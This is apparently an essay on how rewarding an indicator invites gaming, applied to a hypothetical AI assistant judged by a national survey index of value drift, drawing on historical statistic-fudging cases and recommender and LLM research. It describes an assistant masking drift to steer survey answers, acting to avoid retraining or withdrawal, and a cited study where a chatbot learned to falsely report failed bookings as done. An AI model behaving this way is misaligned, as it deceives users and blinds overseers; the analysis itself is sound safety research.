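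In the extreme case, it is best not to reward the indicator at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom imagine a building contractor whose client can measure whether the job finishes on time but not how carefully the contractor works. If the job is worthless without care, any bonus for speed is a mistake, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes the contractor is willing to do a reasonable amount of careful work for a fixed fee. An assistant would need a similar disposition, such as one from earlier training that made it respect users' values without any reward from the index. Without it, removing the reward just returns the country to the first row of the table.

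The regulator can also make masking harder. In this model, reducing m from 1.6 to 0.1 doesn't change true drift, but at w = 1 it raises the published figure from 3.0 to 4.5, close to the true value. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's framework to AI alignment and argues that the structure of the performance metric is unusually transparent there. That is true of w, which the developer sets, but much less true of m, because nobody knows how easily an assistant could change the way a population answers questions.

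### When masking ability varies

If the office did know k and m, it could correct the index. If the index fell from 5 to 3 and the office knew that a fifth of any fall is real, it could calculate that true drift was 4.6. Masking would then distort the published figure without destroying any information.

That repair fails when the ability to mask differs from place to place by amounts the office doesn't know. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, studied a model in which

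what an observer sees = natural action + stakes × gaming ability.

The natural action is what someone would do if nothing depended on it. A search engine, for example, is meant to rank websites by relevance, but some owners are better than others at raising their site's rank. If all owners were equally skilled at this, the order would still be right. Because they aren't, a site may rank high because it is relevant or because its owner is skilled at raising its rank.

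Suppose the office compares regions, and the assistant masks drift better in some of them, perhaps because people there use it more. In region A, true drift is 4 and the assistant masks 1.1 points per unit of reward. In region B, true drift is 5 and the assistant masks 2.1 points per unit. At w = 1, both regions show 2.9. At w = 2, A shows 1.8 and B shows 0.8, so B looks better even though it has more drift.

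Across many regions, let true drift have a standard deviation of 1 and masking ability a standard deviation of 0.5, with no connection between the two. The correlation between the index and the truth is then

1/√(1 + 0.25w²),

which is 0.89 at w = 1, 0.71 at w = 2 and 0.45 at w = 4. In the last case, only a fifth of the variation in the index reflects real differences in drift. The rest reflects where the assistant is good at masking. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, found the same exchange in a more general setting: as stakes rise, behaviour reveals more about gaming ability and less about natural actions. They also found that showing the data to additional observers can make it worse for the existing ones. A school authority that started choosing assistants by the regulator's index would raise the stakes for everyone who relied on it.

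These figures hold only if masking ability is unrelated to drift. But in regions where people talk with the assistant most, the assistant probably has more influence on both their values and their answers. If the correlation between drift and masking ability is 0.5, the correlation between the index and the truth drops to 0.87, 0.50 and 0 at the same three rewards. Above w = 4, the correlation between the index and the truth is negative, so the regions with the most drift tend to look the best.

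Frankel and Kartik advise anyone who must use such data to give them less weight than they seem to justify. They work through a case in which natural actions and gaming ability vary equally. A decision-maker who ignores manipulation gives the data a weight of 1. One who keeps adjusting the weight until it fits the data it produces ends up at about 0.68. The most accurate decisions come from a weight of about 0.59, because a slight underreaction itself loses almost no accuracy and noticeably reduces manipulation. At that weight, the data become good enough to justify a weight of 0.74, so the decision-maker has to resist raising it. The best weight gets closer to zero as manipulation gets easier. Frankel and Kartik call their model deliberately stylised, and its decision-maker cares only about accuracy. A regulator who also wants the reward to reduce real drift might accept a somewhat worse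 index.

### Rare, large errors

Selection alone can ruin an indicator that is occasionally wrong by a very large amount, even if no agent changes its behavior in response. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a measure as the goal plus an error and ask whether the measure still tracks the goal among the options with the highest scores.

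The answer depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how often very large values occur. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, the relationship fades extremely slowly. With an initial correlation of 0.99, by El-Mhamdi and Hoang's approximation, selection becomes a concern only when someone picks about one option in 50 billion. But if the goal has a limited range and the error follows a power law, in which huge errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve, pushing up the measure helps at first and later does harm, until the chosen options are no better than random ones. By their rule of thumb for this case, it is risky to select more narrowly than the top 14% when the correlation is 0.99, or the top 49% when it is 0.9. Choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

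The harm arises because an option can reach an extreme score only through a large error. Options that serve the goal badly need the largest errors to reach such a score, and when errors follow a power law, those errors tend to exceed the size needed by the most. The worse options among the top scorers therefore have slightly higher scores.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system whose user gradually comes to want whatever the system has already shown. They chose among 100,000 settings of the system using a measure that underestimated this influence but still had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The setting that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best available setting scored 56,539. They don't consider such a simple example compelling evidence about real systems, but the measure failed because it misjudged how far the system changes its users,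 and an index of value change might make the same mistake.

These results mostly assume that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. With bell curves, dependence did not change the kind of outcome. As long as the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps improving even while its correlation with the measure among the top scorers falls towards zero, a combination they call benign. They also constructed a heavy-tailed case in which large errors go with low values of the goal, and optimising the measure drives the goal to its minimum. Surprisingly, the goal reaches that minimum faster when the error has a lighter tail, so the link between error and goal can matter as much as the size of the tail.

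Sampling error in a survey of thousands of people closely follows a bell curve, but masking may not. Most versions of an assistant might mask nothing, and a very few might mask a great deal. Suppose true drift varies between versions around an average of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one version in 1,000 masks 3 points. A developer who tests ten versions and keeps the one with the lowest measured drift will almost certainly choose one that masks nothing, with true drift of about 4.2. If the developer tests 100, the chosen version's true drift will usually be about 3.75. Among 10,000 versions, about ten will mask, and the developer will choose one of them. The index will then show drift of about 1.2, but true drift will be about 4.2, the same as when the developer tested only ten versions.

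### When optimising a proxy is harmless or helps

Campbell's law has exceptions, because some indicators improve when the stakes rise. *Stakes and Signals* describes a natural experiment in Brazil, where similar students took the same test either as a low-stakes check on their schools or as an entrance exam for the country's top universities. The gap between richer and poorer students was wider on the high-stakes exam, which is consistent with wealthy families paying for test preparation. Yet the high-stakes scores better predicted how students later did at college.

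This can happen when the people who are best at gaming a measure also tend to have more of what it measures. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) states the condition more generally, that manipulation can improve a prediction if ease of manipulation is correlated with the outcome. For the drift index, the correlation would help only if the assistant masked best in the regions where it had changed people least. If masking and actual change had a correlation of −0.5, the index's correlation with the truth would be 0.76 when w = 4, compared with 0.45 if they were unrelated. But heavy use makes the assistant more likely to mask best where it has changed people most.

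Chasing a proxy can also do good if the proxy is close enough to the goal. Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, treats the proxy and the goal as two directions, and the cosine of the angle between them gives the benefit to the goal from effort aimed purely at the proxy. At 60 degrees, each unit of effort yields half a unit of benefit. At 90 degrees it yields none, and beyond that it does harm. Braganza also simulated competitors who need a proxy to survive, as scientists need publications. Corruption levelled off at a point that depended on how informative the proxy was and how much the competitors cared about the goal for its own sake. For the assistant, the angle is small when it reduces real drift, but 90 degrees or more when it only masks drift.

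In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which resources are limited and the proxy covers only some of what people value. In this model, maximising the proxy eventually drives everything it omits to the lowest possible level. In Neth's example, happiness and beauty matter equally, but the proxy counts only happiness. A world that starts with 3 units of each ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so its total value falls from 6 to 4.25. A world that starts with 2 units of each ends in the same place, but its total value rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25.

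Neth proposes a condition, Actual Balance, under which optimizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now. The condition holds if some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum today and every possible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. The drift index plausibly meets it, because it leaves out people's freedom to revise their values, which few would give up entirely to keep the index flat. The condition concerns only the long run. It doesn't establish how soon the damage would start, and moderate pressure on the index could do good in the meantime.

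*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also supports moderation, in this case of an agent's capability. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed goal defined by outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces valuable results.

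The right amount is hard to find. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that the conditions for a good outcome are so narrow that failure is plausibly the default. Their first claim is convincing for an index of values, since ten yearly figures can't show whether one version in 1,000 masks 3 points. Their second claim is weaker, because they infer it from the general mathematics of errors without measuring how often the errors in real indicators meet the favourable conditions.

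A regulator who doesn't know the breaking point could still proceed carefully. Neth suggests optimising a proxy until things start to get worse, then stopping to build a better one. This requires only a way to tell whether things are improving, not an exact measure of the goal. A university department that floods journals with thin papers can usually tell that its research is suffering. With value change, the index was supposed to show whether things were improving. In the search through 10,000 versions, a regulator who watched only the index would have seen the best result so far just as true drift had begun to rise again.

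## What happened when public statistics were tied to rewards

Governments have often attached rewards to statistics, and in a few cases researchers later worked out how far the figures differed from the facts. Some officials falsified their records, while others kept accurate records but changed their work to produce better numbers. In at least one case, the reward seems to have brought a large, real improvement.

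### Thefts worth $49

As a candidate in 1968, Richard Nixon proposed making Washington, D.C. a model of crime control. The federal government ran the city, so his administration could act there directly. Jerry Wilson became the city's police chief in August 1969 and reportedly threatened to replace commanders who failed to reduce crime. The public watched the FBI's Crime Index, a plain count of seven kinds of serious offence. It included thefts only if the stolen goods were worth at least $50, and police officers had to estimate the value of goods they couldn't see.

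The city's recorded index crimes fell from 30,999 in the first half of 1970 to 25,876 in the first half of 1971. A 29% drop in thefts of $50 or more accounted for nearly a third of the decline. Patrick Collins, a reporter for the *Washington Daily News*, found thefts that officers had valued at about $49, although insurers had paid some of the victims several hundred dollars more. The police answered that valuing missing property is difficult and that officers had always made mistakes.

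Seidman and Couzens (1974), in *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, tested that answer. If the mistakes were nothing new, monthly totals of thefts above and below $50 should have kept their usual relationship after Wilson took over. The totals had risen and fallen roughly together since at least January 1962, but they diverged after August 1969. In the two years before Wilson's appointment, a month with 100 more large thefts typically had about 124 more small ones. In the two years after it, such a month had only about 31 more, a link too weak to distinguish from chance.

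Seidman and Couzens thought it unlikely that the anti-crime programme had deterred only expensive thefts, since often nobody knows how large a theft is until an officer values the stolen goods. The police argued that more small thefts now reached the central records because Wilson had abolished the complaint books in which stations used to note petty thefts. Seidman and Couzens removed thefts of under $5 from the data and found almost the same pattern.

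After a meeting with Nixon, Wilson announced an outside audit. The consulting firm Ernst & Ernst checked 440 thefts that officers had valued at between $35 and $65, and found 74 errors. Of these, 64 made the theft look less serious and nine made it look more serious. Random mistakes would have split more evenly. But the audit covered only the period from July 1969 onward, so it couldn't show whether such errors had become more common under Wilson.

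Other offences were harder to play down. To keep a burglary out of the index, an officer had to ignore the break-in and then undervalue the goods. A robbery victim was present at the crime and may object if the report understates it. Seidman and Couzens found signs that officers had downgraded some burglaries, but couldn't tell whether they had also downgraded robberies. Recorded robberies fell by only 5% between the two half-years.

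This false reporting explains at least part of the decline. Seidman and Couzens couldn't say how much, or whether crime had fallen at all. The *Washington Post* concluded that headquarters had not officially ordered anyone to manipulate the figures. But officers knew their chief wanted the number to fall, and a small change in each valuation was enough to lower it.

In 1973 the FBI began counting all thefts, whatever their value. Officers no longer had a reason to record the value of a theft as $49, but researchers lost the comparison that had exposed the practice. Police could still keep a crime out of the figures by not recording it. The *Post* had found that officers filed no written report on almost 40% of calls about major crimes.

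Most of the 29 other cities that Seidman and Couzens examined showed no similar break, but Baltimore did, as did five others at some point. The rest could still have falsified their figures, because the test can't detect falsification that affects both kinds of theft equally or that stays the same throughout.

### Arrests that did not reduce crime

In 1994 New York's police introduced Compstat, a system in which commanders had to account for the latest crime figures in their areas at often combative meetings. Other cities copied it. *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability* (Eckhouse, 2020) reports that cities using Compstat each made at least 3,500 more minor arrests a year, with no fall in serious crime.

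Police in these cities also more often classified reported rapes as "unfounded", meaning they had concluded that no crime took place. Eckhouse used this as a measure of data manipulation because national records preserve these decisions for rape but not for other violent crimes. The harm can go beyond the statistics. In 2002, New York police recorded a string of sexual assaults in one neighbourhood as trespassing and other minor offences, and nobody noticed the pattern until the attacker confessed.

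The extra arrests were real, so they are a distortion of police work and not of its records. Eckhouse's model shows how closer monitoring can cause this even among officers who want to serve the public. An officer can do nothing, make minor arrests, or take on slow work that may fail, such as a difficult investigation. A supervisor who checks can't distinguish an investigation that has stalled from idleness, and penalises both. If m is the chance of a check, z the penalty and p the chance that the slow work succeeds, the three choices are worth

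doing nothing = s − mz,

minor arrests = a,

slow work = l − (1 − p)mz,

where s, a and l are their values to the officer without any checks.

Suppose that s is 12, a is 6, l is 10, p is one half and z is 20. Without checks, the officer does nothing. With a 30% chance of a check, doing nothing, making minor arrests and investigating are worth 6, 6 and 7, so the officer investigates. With a 50% chance, they are worth 2, 6 and 5, so the officer stops investigating and makes minor arrests instead.

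An AI assistant could face a similar choice. Helping someone think through a career change may leave their survey answers unsettled for a year, whereas a stock phrase about success could steady their next answer. A developer who checked the index monthly instead of yearly would favour the stock phrase more strongly.

### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Each May, children in Chicago's public schools took a multiple-choice test of reading and mathematics. Until 1996, parents and teachers mainly used the scores to see how a child was doing. The school system then began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of pupils reached national norms in reading. It could close a school that didn't improve and dismiss or reassign its staff. Pupils in three grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up. School staff still collected the answer sheets and tidied them, erasing stray marks and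 darkening faint ones, before sending them away for scoring.

Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples*, looked for two traces that a teacher who changed answers would probably leave. One was a jump in a class's scores followed by an unusually small gain, or a fall, the next year. The other was strange answers, such as many pupils giving the same run of answers, or pupils missing easy questions but getting hard ones right. In most classrooms the two traces were largely unrelated, but the jump-and-fall pattern was far more common in classrooms with the strangest answers.

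Jacob and Levitt estimated from this excess that serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. The true share is probably higher, because when they simulated cheating by correcting six answers for half the pupils in a class, their method detected it less than 60% of the time. The method rarely flagged good teaching as cheating.

In spring 2002 the school system let Jacob and Levitt choose more than 100 classrooms to retest a few weeks after the official test. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes oversight of the official test as relatively lax. Specially trained central office staff ran the retests and guarded the answer sheets closely. The table gives the average reading gain since the previous spring, in the test's standard score units. The citywide average gain on the official test was 14.3.

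| Classrooms | Gain on official test | Gain on retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |

The second row comes closest to masking. These classes looked slightly better than average on the official test, so anyone who checked only for surprising scores would have missed them. On the retest, their pupils had made only about half the usual progress.

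Teachers also cheated more when they had more to gain. Jacob and Levitt suspected cheating on 1.1% of classroom tests by the strictest definition. In classes with weak previous results (one standard deviation below average), the probation policy raised that rate by about 0.43 percentage points, and the end of automatic promotion raised it by about 0.65. Classes with strong results showed no significant change. The threat of dismissal was enough to increase cheating, since the city didn't dismiss the staff of any elementary school on probation during the study.

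Cheating also depended on opportunity. It was about 50% more likely where teachers gave the test to their own pupils, and 65% less likely in classrooms that combined grades, where a teacher would have had to work with two different sets of correct answers.

Cheating did not explain most of the city's improvement. The Chicago Reporter covered an early version of the research, which estimated that cheating occurred in about 2% of classrooms and accounted for no more than 10% of the test-score gains. In the table, the classes with large gains and no suspicious answers kept their gains on the retest, which suggests real learning.

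Test scores can misrepresent what pupils know even when the answers are honest. Jacob and Levitt cite research showing that much of the gain under high-stakes testing did not carry over to other tests of seemingly the same skills. Teachers had apparently shifted their lessons towards the test. A retest with a similar exam can expose altered answer sheets but not this change in teaching, because the pupils really can answer those questions.

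### Air pollution and city revenue in China

Chinese cities needed enough "blue sky days", days with an air pollution index of 100 or less, to win a national model-city award. From 2007 the requirement was 85% of days. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data*, a study of official figures from 37 large cities between 2000 and 2009, found a suspicious break at 100 in the reported scores. In the last quarter of the year, cities that won the award were less likely to report a score just above 100 if they were close to the required number of blue sky days.

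The same study found that the index still correlated with visibility and with satellite measurements of particles in the air. Officials who lower a reading from 103 to 99 barely change the index, but they add a day to the count of blue-sky days. A regulator who used the index would have lost less information than one who counted blue-sky days.

Automatic monitoring later gave a more direct measure of the error. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported levels of PM10, a measure of small particles in the air, just before and just after each city's monitoring became automatic. Reported levels rose 35% immediately and stayed higher. If the new readings were right, the old ones had shown only about three quarters of the true pollution.

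The 35% jump reflects a change in reporting, since the air can't have become that much dirtier in city after city on the day of the switch. Some of the jump may have come from better equipment rather than an end to falsification. After the switch, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests that the false figures had led them to underestimate the danger.

Chinese officials still falsify figures that affect how their superiors judge them. In June 2026 the Communist Party's anti-corruption authorities publicised three cases of local governments inventing achievements. Wei (2026) reports in *Just how far are China's local officials going falsifying performance data* that the city of Nanning inflated its 2024 revenue by 2.83 billion yuan, about $417 million. The city had given 15 plots of land to state-owned companies for free. It then assigned prices to the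 plots, recorded the companies' payments as revenue and returned the money as compensation. One plot went through as many as 18 transactions.

In Jiuquan, officials allegedly described a landscaping project as flood and pollution control to obtain 55.95 million yuan from special government bonds. Unlike Nanning, which invented revenue, Jiuquan is accused of misstating the purpose of real spending. The authorities chose which cases to publicise, so the announcement shows that the practice continues but not how common it is.

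Nanning's accounts would have passed a check of whether the money had arrived, because the payments really took place. To discover the fraud, someone had to follow the money back to the companies.

### Shorter waits in English hospitals

In England, the National Health Service set a target that no emergency patient should wait more than four hours for treatment. Kelman and Friedman studied all 155 hospital trusts, the bodies that run the country's public hospitals, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*. Waiting times fell sharply between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of any of the harmful side effects others had predicted.

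According to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, a summary of later research, managers risked losing their jobs if their hospitals did badly. The fine for missing the target was more than twice what a hospital earned from an average emergency patient. Hospitals installed systems to track waits and hired staff to warn doctors when a patient was approaching four hours.

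Records of 15 million visits from 2011 to 2013 show a large spike in visits that ended around the four-hour mark. Staff could have produced that spike by hurrying or by writing down a convenient time. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimated that the four-hour target shortened affected waits by 21 minutes and reduced deaths among patients by 14%. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them to hospital. After examining how ill patients were and how crowded the hospitals were, Gruber and colleagues concluded that the shorter waits had saved the lives.

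The fall in deaths is stronger evidence than the waiting times. The target didn't directly reward reducing deaths, and the researchers linked the hospital visits to national death records, which are much harder for an emergency department to alter than a discharge time.

The target did change medical decisions, so Kelman and Friedman's finding of no dysfunction doesn't settle whether it caused any in later years. Some of those changes cost money, although patients seem to have benefited overall. Graham Cookson's study of waiting-time targets in the English health service was less favourable. According to a summary by OHE, a British health economics research organisation, he found that the targets reduced waits but worsened other measures of quality, such as how often patients had to return to hospital.

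### What separates the cases

High stakes alone can't explain why some of these figures were corrupted and others weren't. English hospital managers could lose their jobs over waiting times, much as Washington's commanders could over crime. But within Chicago, higher stakes did increase cheating, mainly in the classes that the new rules threatened.

A better explanation is that hospitals could reduce waiting times by hiring staff, tracking patients and changing the order of work. A police commander has much less control over how many burglaries take place. Eckhouse similarly argues that holding officials responsible for outcomes they only partly control gives them a stronger incentive to manipulate the data. In the simple model of the national assistant, hospitals have a large k, meaning real improvement takes little effort, and police commanders have a small one.

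Who controlled the records and how hard they were to falsify also mattered. Washington's police could move a theft out of the index by changing one number, but a robbery victim could contradict them. Chicago's teachers handled their own school's answer sheets, and they cheated less when cheating was harder. These comparisons are more informative than the contrast between countries, because schools and police forces under the same rules behaved differently when only the difficulty of cheating or the opportunity for it changed.

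A second source helped expose nearly all the false figures. Collins used insurance payments, Jacob and Levitt used retests guarded against cheating, and Greenstone and colleagues used automatic monitors. These sources appeared after the distortion had begun, and officials could not easily alter them. Without such a source, statistics are easier to corrupt and the corruption is less likely to be discovered. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often rewarded statistics become corrupt.

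The national survey index would resemble Washington's crime figures more than England's waiting times, because nobody yet knows a reliable way for an assistant to keep a population's values steady, apart from having less influence on people. Teaching people to give a familiar answer may be much easier. The index has one advantage over the crime figures, because the statistical office would keep the records instead of the assistant. But the assistant could still distort the index by influencing people's answers.

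### What carries over to an AI system

Jacob and Levitt's method worked because a cheating teacher's influence ended with the school year. Pupils scored lower the next year under a new teacher, and retesting them without their old teacher removed the false gain. A national AI assistant would stay with the same people from one survey to the next. If it had taught them a stock answer, they would repeat it even in a supervised retest with no assistant present, so the score would not fall and the retest would appear to confirm it.

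Comparing places would also be less useful. About 95% of Chicago's classrooms showed no sign of serious cheating, so the others stood out. Teachers decided separately whether to cheat, whereas copies of one assistant tend to behave the same way. If the assistant masked two points of value change in every region, each regional figure would be two points too low and the differences between regions would look normal.

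The assistant would also need less effort and face less risk than a teacher, who has to alter answer sheets by hand and risks a career. It could describe success in a particular way in ten million conversations with no extra work in any of them. It could also spread its influence thinly, which might make it harder to detect. In Jacob and Levitt's simulations, changing six answers for half a class was harder to detect when the changes fell on scattered questions, and their method then caught only 34% of cases.

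Most teachers apparently didn't engage in serious cheating, even though punishment was extremely rare. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous decade of Chicago disciplining anyone for cheating on the test. Some teachers had little to gain, but honesty probably restrained others. Training might give an AI assistant a comparable reluctance to manipulate people's answers. Every copy would share that reluctance or lack it, so the country might have almost no masking or masking everywhere. Chicago's 5% is little help in judging which is more likely.

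AI systems are easier to study than officials because developers can experiment on them. Nobody could rerun 1969 in Washington with a police chief who made no threats, but a developer can give an assistant the same conversation thousands of times and change only whether it is told about the survey. The developer can also train one version with the penalty for measured change and another without it, then compare how the two talk about ambition or generosity. With users' permission, researchers could also examine real conversations, whereas Seidman and Couzens could not examine officers' unrecorded judgments.

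Such experiments work only if the assistant behaves in them as it does with the public and researchers know what to look for. A theft valued at $49 is suspicious because it falls just under the $50 threshold. Researchers have no similar threshold for telling a helpful remark about a balanced life from one that will keep a survey answer steady.

Chicago had to investigate teachers one at a time, and could afford to retest only 120 classrooms in a year when Jacob and Levitt expected about 200 to cheat. A developer has the further advantage of being able to retrain an assistant and change every copy in a single update. But if the developer can judge the new version only by the index, retraining creates the same pressure to distort the index again.

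## What would lead an AI system to act on the indicators

Chicago's teachers knew about the probation policy and could work out what a low score would mean for them. An AI assistant may not know that a national index of values exists, or may have no reason to care about it. The index influences the assistant only if a good score makes some of its behaviour more likely. That can happen in four ways, only one of which requires the assistant to know about the index.

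### Four routes from the index to behaviour

The most obvious cause is training on the index, as in the example of the yearly penalty. A yearly figure is a poor training signal, because one number covers millions of conversations and doesn't show which of them changed it. A developer could instead ask survey respondents for permission to link their answers to their conversations, then train a second model to predict how a conversation will change someone's answers. The assistant could then receive a penalty after every conversation. But because the second model would be trained on survey answers, it would assign a low penalty to anything that keeps people's answers steady, including a stock phrase.

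The index can affect an assistant's training even if the developer never uses it, because the paid reviewers and ordinary users who rate the assistant's replies also read the news. If the statistical office reports a shift towards personal success and newspapers blame the assistant, reviewers may start to mark down replies that encourage ambition. The assistant then learns to avoid whatever the reviewers think caused the shift. Users who ask about the report may prefer a reassuring answer, and each thumbs-up for such an answer rewards the assistant for changing how people interpret the index.

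Developers and governments can also select assistants by their scores. A developer might keep the version whose users drifted least, or a ministry might renew the contract of the assistant with the steadiest index. Such selection mostly picks up large differences. Suppose two towns use different versions, individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the office surveys a new sample of 2,000 people in each town every year. The sampling error in each town's yearly change is then about 0.6 points. A version that masks 0.3 points would still lose more than a third of the time to an otherwise identical one that masks nothing, while a version that masks 3 points would almost always win.

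Finally, the assistant may have an aim of its own that a bad score threatens, such as staying in use or avoiding correction. Unlike the other routes, this one depends on the assistant's understanding. It would have to know about the index, have some idea of how its conversations affect the answers, and expect its developer to retrain or withdraw it over a bad score. This route could also be the fastest, because the assistant could change its behaviour as soon as it came across a news report about the index, without being trained on the index.

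### When a system gains from changing opinion

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) works out the logic these routes share in a simpler system, an imagined algorithm that chooses posts for a user and is rewarded for clicks. Its designers want it to find posts that suit the user's interests. But the posts also influence the user's opinions, and a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. The algorithm could therefore get more reward by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

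Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive, meaning that influencing the user's opinion is a way to get reward. The test is to imagine changing only how the algorithm's best choice of post affects opinion, so that the user ends up with the opinion some other post would have produced. If the expected reward changes, and the same holds for every equally good strategy, the algorithm has this incentive.

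Some invented numbers make the test concrete. A calm post has a 50% chance of a click today and an angry one has a 40% chance. The user will then see ten more posts. After the calm post, the user clicks on each of these with a probability of 30%. After the angry post, the user is more excitable and the probability is 50%. The expected number of clicks is

calm post: 0.5 + 10 × 0.3 = 3.5,

angry post: 0.4 + 10 × 0.5 = 5.4.

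The angry post gives the algorithm the highest total. If the user saw the angry post but kept the opinions that the calm one would have left, the total would be only 0.4 + 3 = 3.4 clicks. The algorithm therefore gains two clicks from the angry post's effect on the user's opinions. If its reward counted only today's click, it would choose the calm post, regardless of the user's later opinions.

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, reduce the incentive to change a user's opinion to two conditions: the content influences the opinion, and the changed opinion influences the algorithm's reward. They think designers can do little about the first condition, but designers choose what the reward depends on. In a causal diagram, the two conditions form a path from the system's decision, through the user's opinion, to the system's reward. Everitt and colleagues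 proved that without such a path no control incentive is possible, whatever numbers are assigned to the diagram. With such a path, at least some numbers produce an incentive, though the diagram can't show how strong it is.

For the national assistant, one such path is

conversations → survey answers → index → reward.

Another path runs through people's values to their answers. The assistant can therefore have a control incentive on both, and which one it mainly acts on depends on how easy masking is compared with changing people's values. It would also benefit from a different starting value for the index, but it has no control incentive on that because the first survey is over.

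Each of the four routes supplies the last arrow, from the index to the reward. An assistant that only sees the index lacks that arrow, so it gains nothing by changing the score. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) makes the same point about recommendation algorithms: influencing something can become one of an algorithm's goals only if the algorithm has both the ability and a motive to influence it.

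An assistant with no motive to change the index can still disturb it. The definition of a control incentive excludes side effects, which can be large. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes a simulated recommender trained so that it gained nothing from changing users' tastes. Tastes still changed, though more slowly than under ordinary training, because users came to like whatever they saw often and an accurate recommender keeps showing people the topics they already like. The national assistant could likewise disturb the index by explaining last year's results.

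Carey and colleagues caution that removing a reward may not be enough. If two quantities usually move together, a system with an incentive to control one may behave as if it had an incentive to control the other. For example, a developer might ignore the index but reward the assistant for keeping its users year after year. If people with settled habits are more loyal customers and steadier survey respondents, the assistant would be under some pressure to make users' survey answers steadier, even though nobody had connected it to the survey.

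### Recommenders that changed their users

The first experiments on these incentives used simulated recommenders, before chatbots were common. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether selection could bring out an incentive that ordinary training had kept hidden. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learning system changes the population that supplies its data. For example, a recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can score higher by improving its predictions or by changing its users until they are easier to predict.

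Krueger and colleagues began with a game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating subtracts half a point in the current round and adds a full point in the next. They trained the programs only on their score in the current round, so the programs should always have defected, and under ordinary training they did. Then the researchers trained many programs in parallel and periodically replaced the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. In large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate.

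The selection step compared only the rewards from the latest round, but it still favoured programs that had cooperated in the previous round, because they started the latest one a point ahead. An assistant could benefit from its own past in the same way. A developer might train it only on the quality of single conversations but choose between versions by this year's index. That comparison would favour a version that had spent the previous year teaching people to give steady answers.

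Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news site. Each time the site showed readers an article, their interest in its topic grew, and readers who liked what they saw visited more often. Over 20 trials, the researchers compared ordinary training with selection among 20 recommenders, scored on how accurately they predicted clicks. Selection produced more accurate recommenders and changed readers' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. With less accurate ones, readers' interests changed less under selection than under ordinary training, so a test on weak systems would have suggested that selection was safe.

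Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared recommenders that plan different distances ahead. One learned to satisfy users' current tastes, and another learned to maximise engagement over a whole series of recommendations. They represented each simulated user's tastes as a direction on a circle. Most users started near 130 degrees, but those with tastes near 80 or 270 degrees chose more predictably, which gave a recommender more engagement.

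The recommender that planned ahead scored 7.49 on engagement and the short-sighted one 5.71, so a company that watched only engagement would have seen a 31% improvement. The far-sighted recommender got its higher score by moving users away from where they had started and gathering them in one region of the circle. Carroll and colleagues also scored the same recommendations by the users' original tastes. The short-sighted recommender scored 1.99 and the far-sighted one −0.08, which means its choices had slightly negative value by those tastes.

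The short-sighted recommender also moved users' tastes in the same direction, though not as far. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that they chose a setting in which a far-sighted system would act on its incentive, and that real settings may differ. Their simulated users followed a model of preference change from economics, and real people's tastes may change differently.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, list reasons why a system might not act on an incentive, including too little data, too little training, or settling on a strategy that is good enough. They expect more manipulation when a system can influence people with little effort and when its training rewards results over a long period. A national assistant meets the first condition. It may not meet the second, because developers can easily collect a rating at the end of a conversation,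 while the effect on a survey might take a year to appear.

### Training on what users approve of

In a simulation, training a language model on ratings of single conversations was enough to produce manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all of their tests. They had it talk with users played by another language model, which also gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then trained Llama on these ratings and repeated the process.

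In one setting, users asked the chatbot to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea. Its ratings rose even though the bookings had failed. In other settings, it learned to encourage harmful plans and to agree with users' political views, however extreme. The bad behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more severe.

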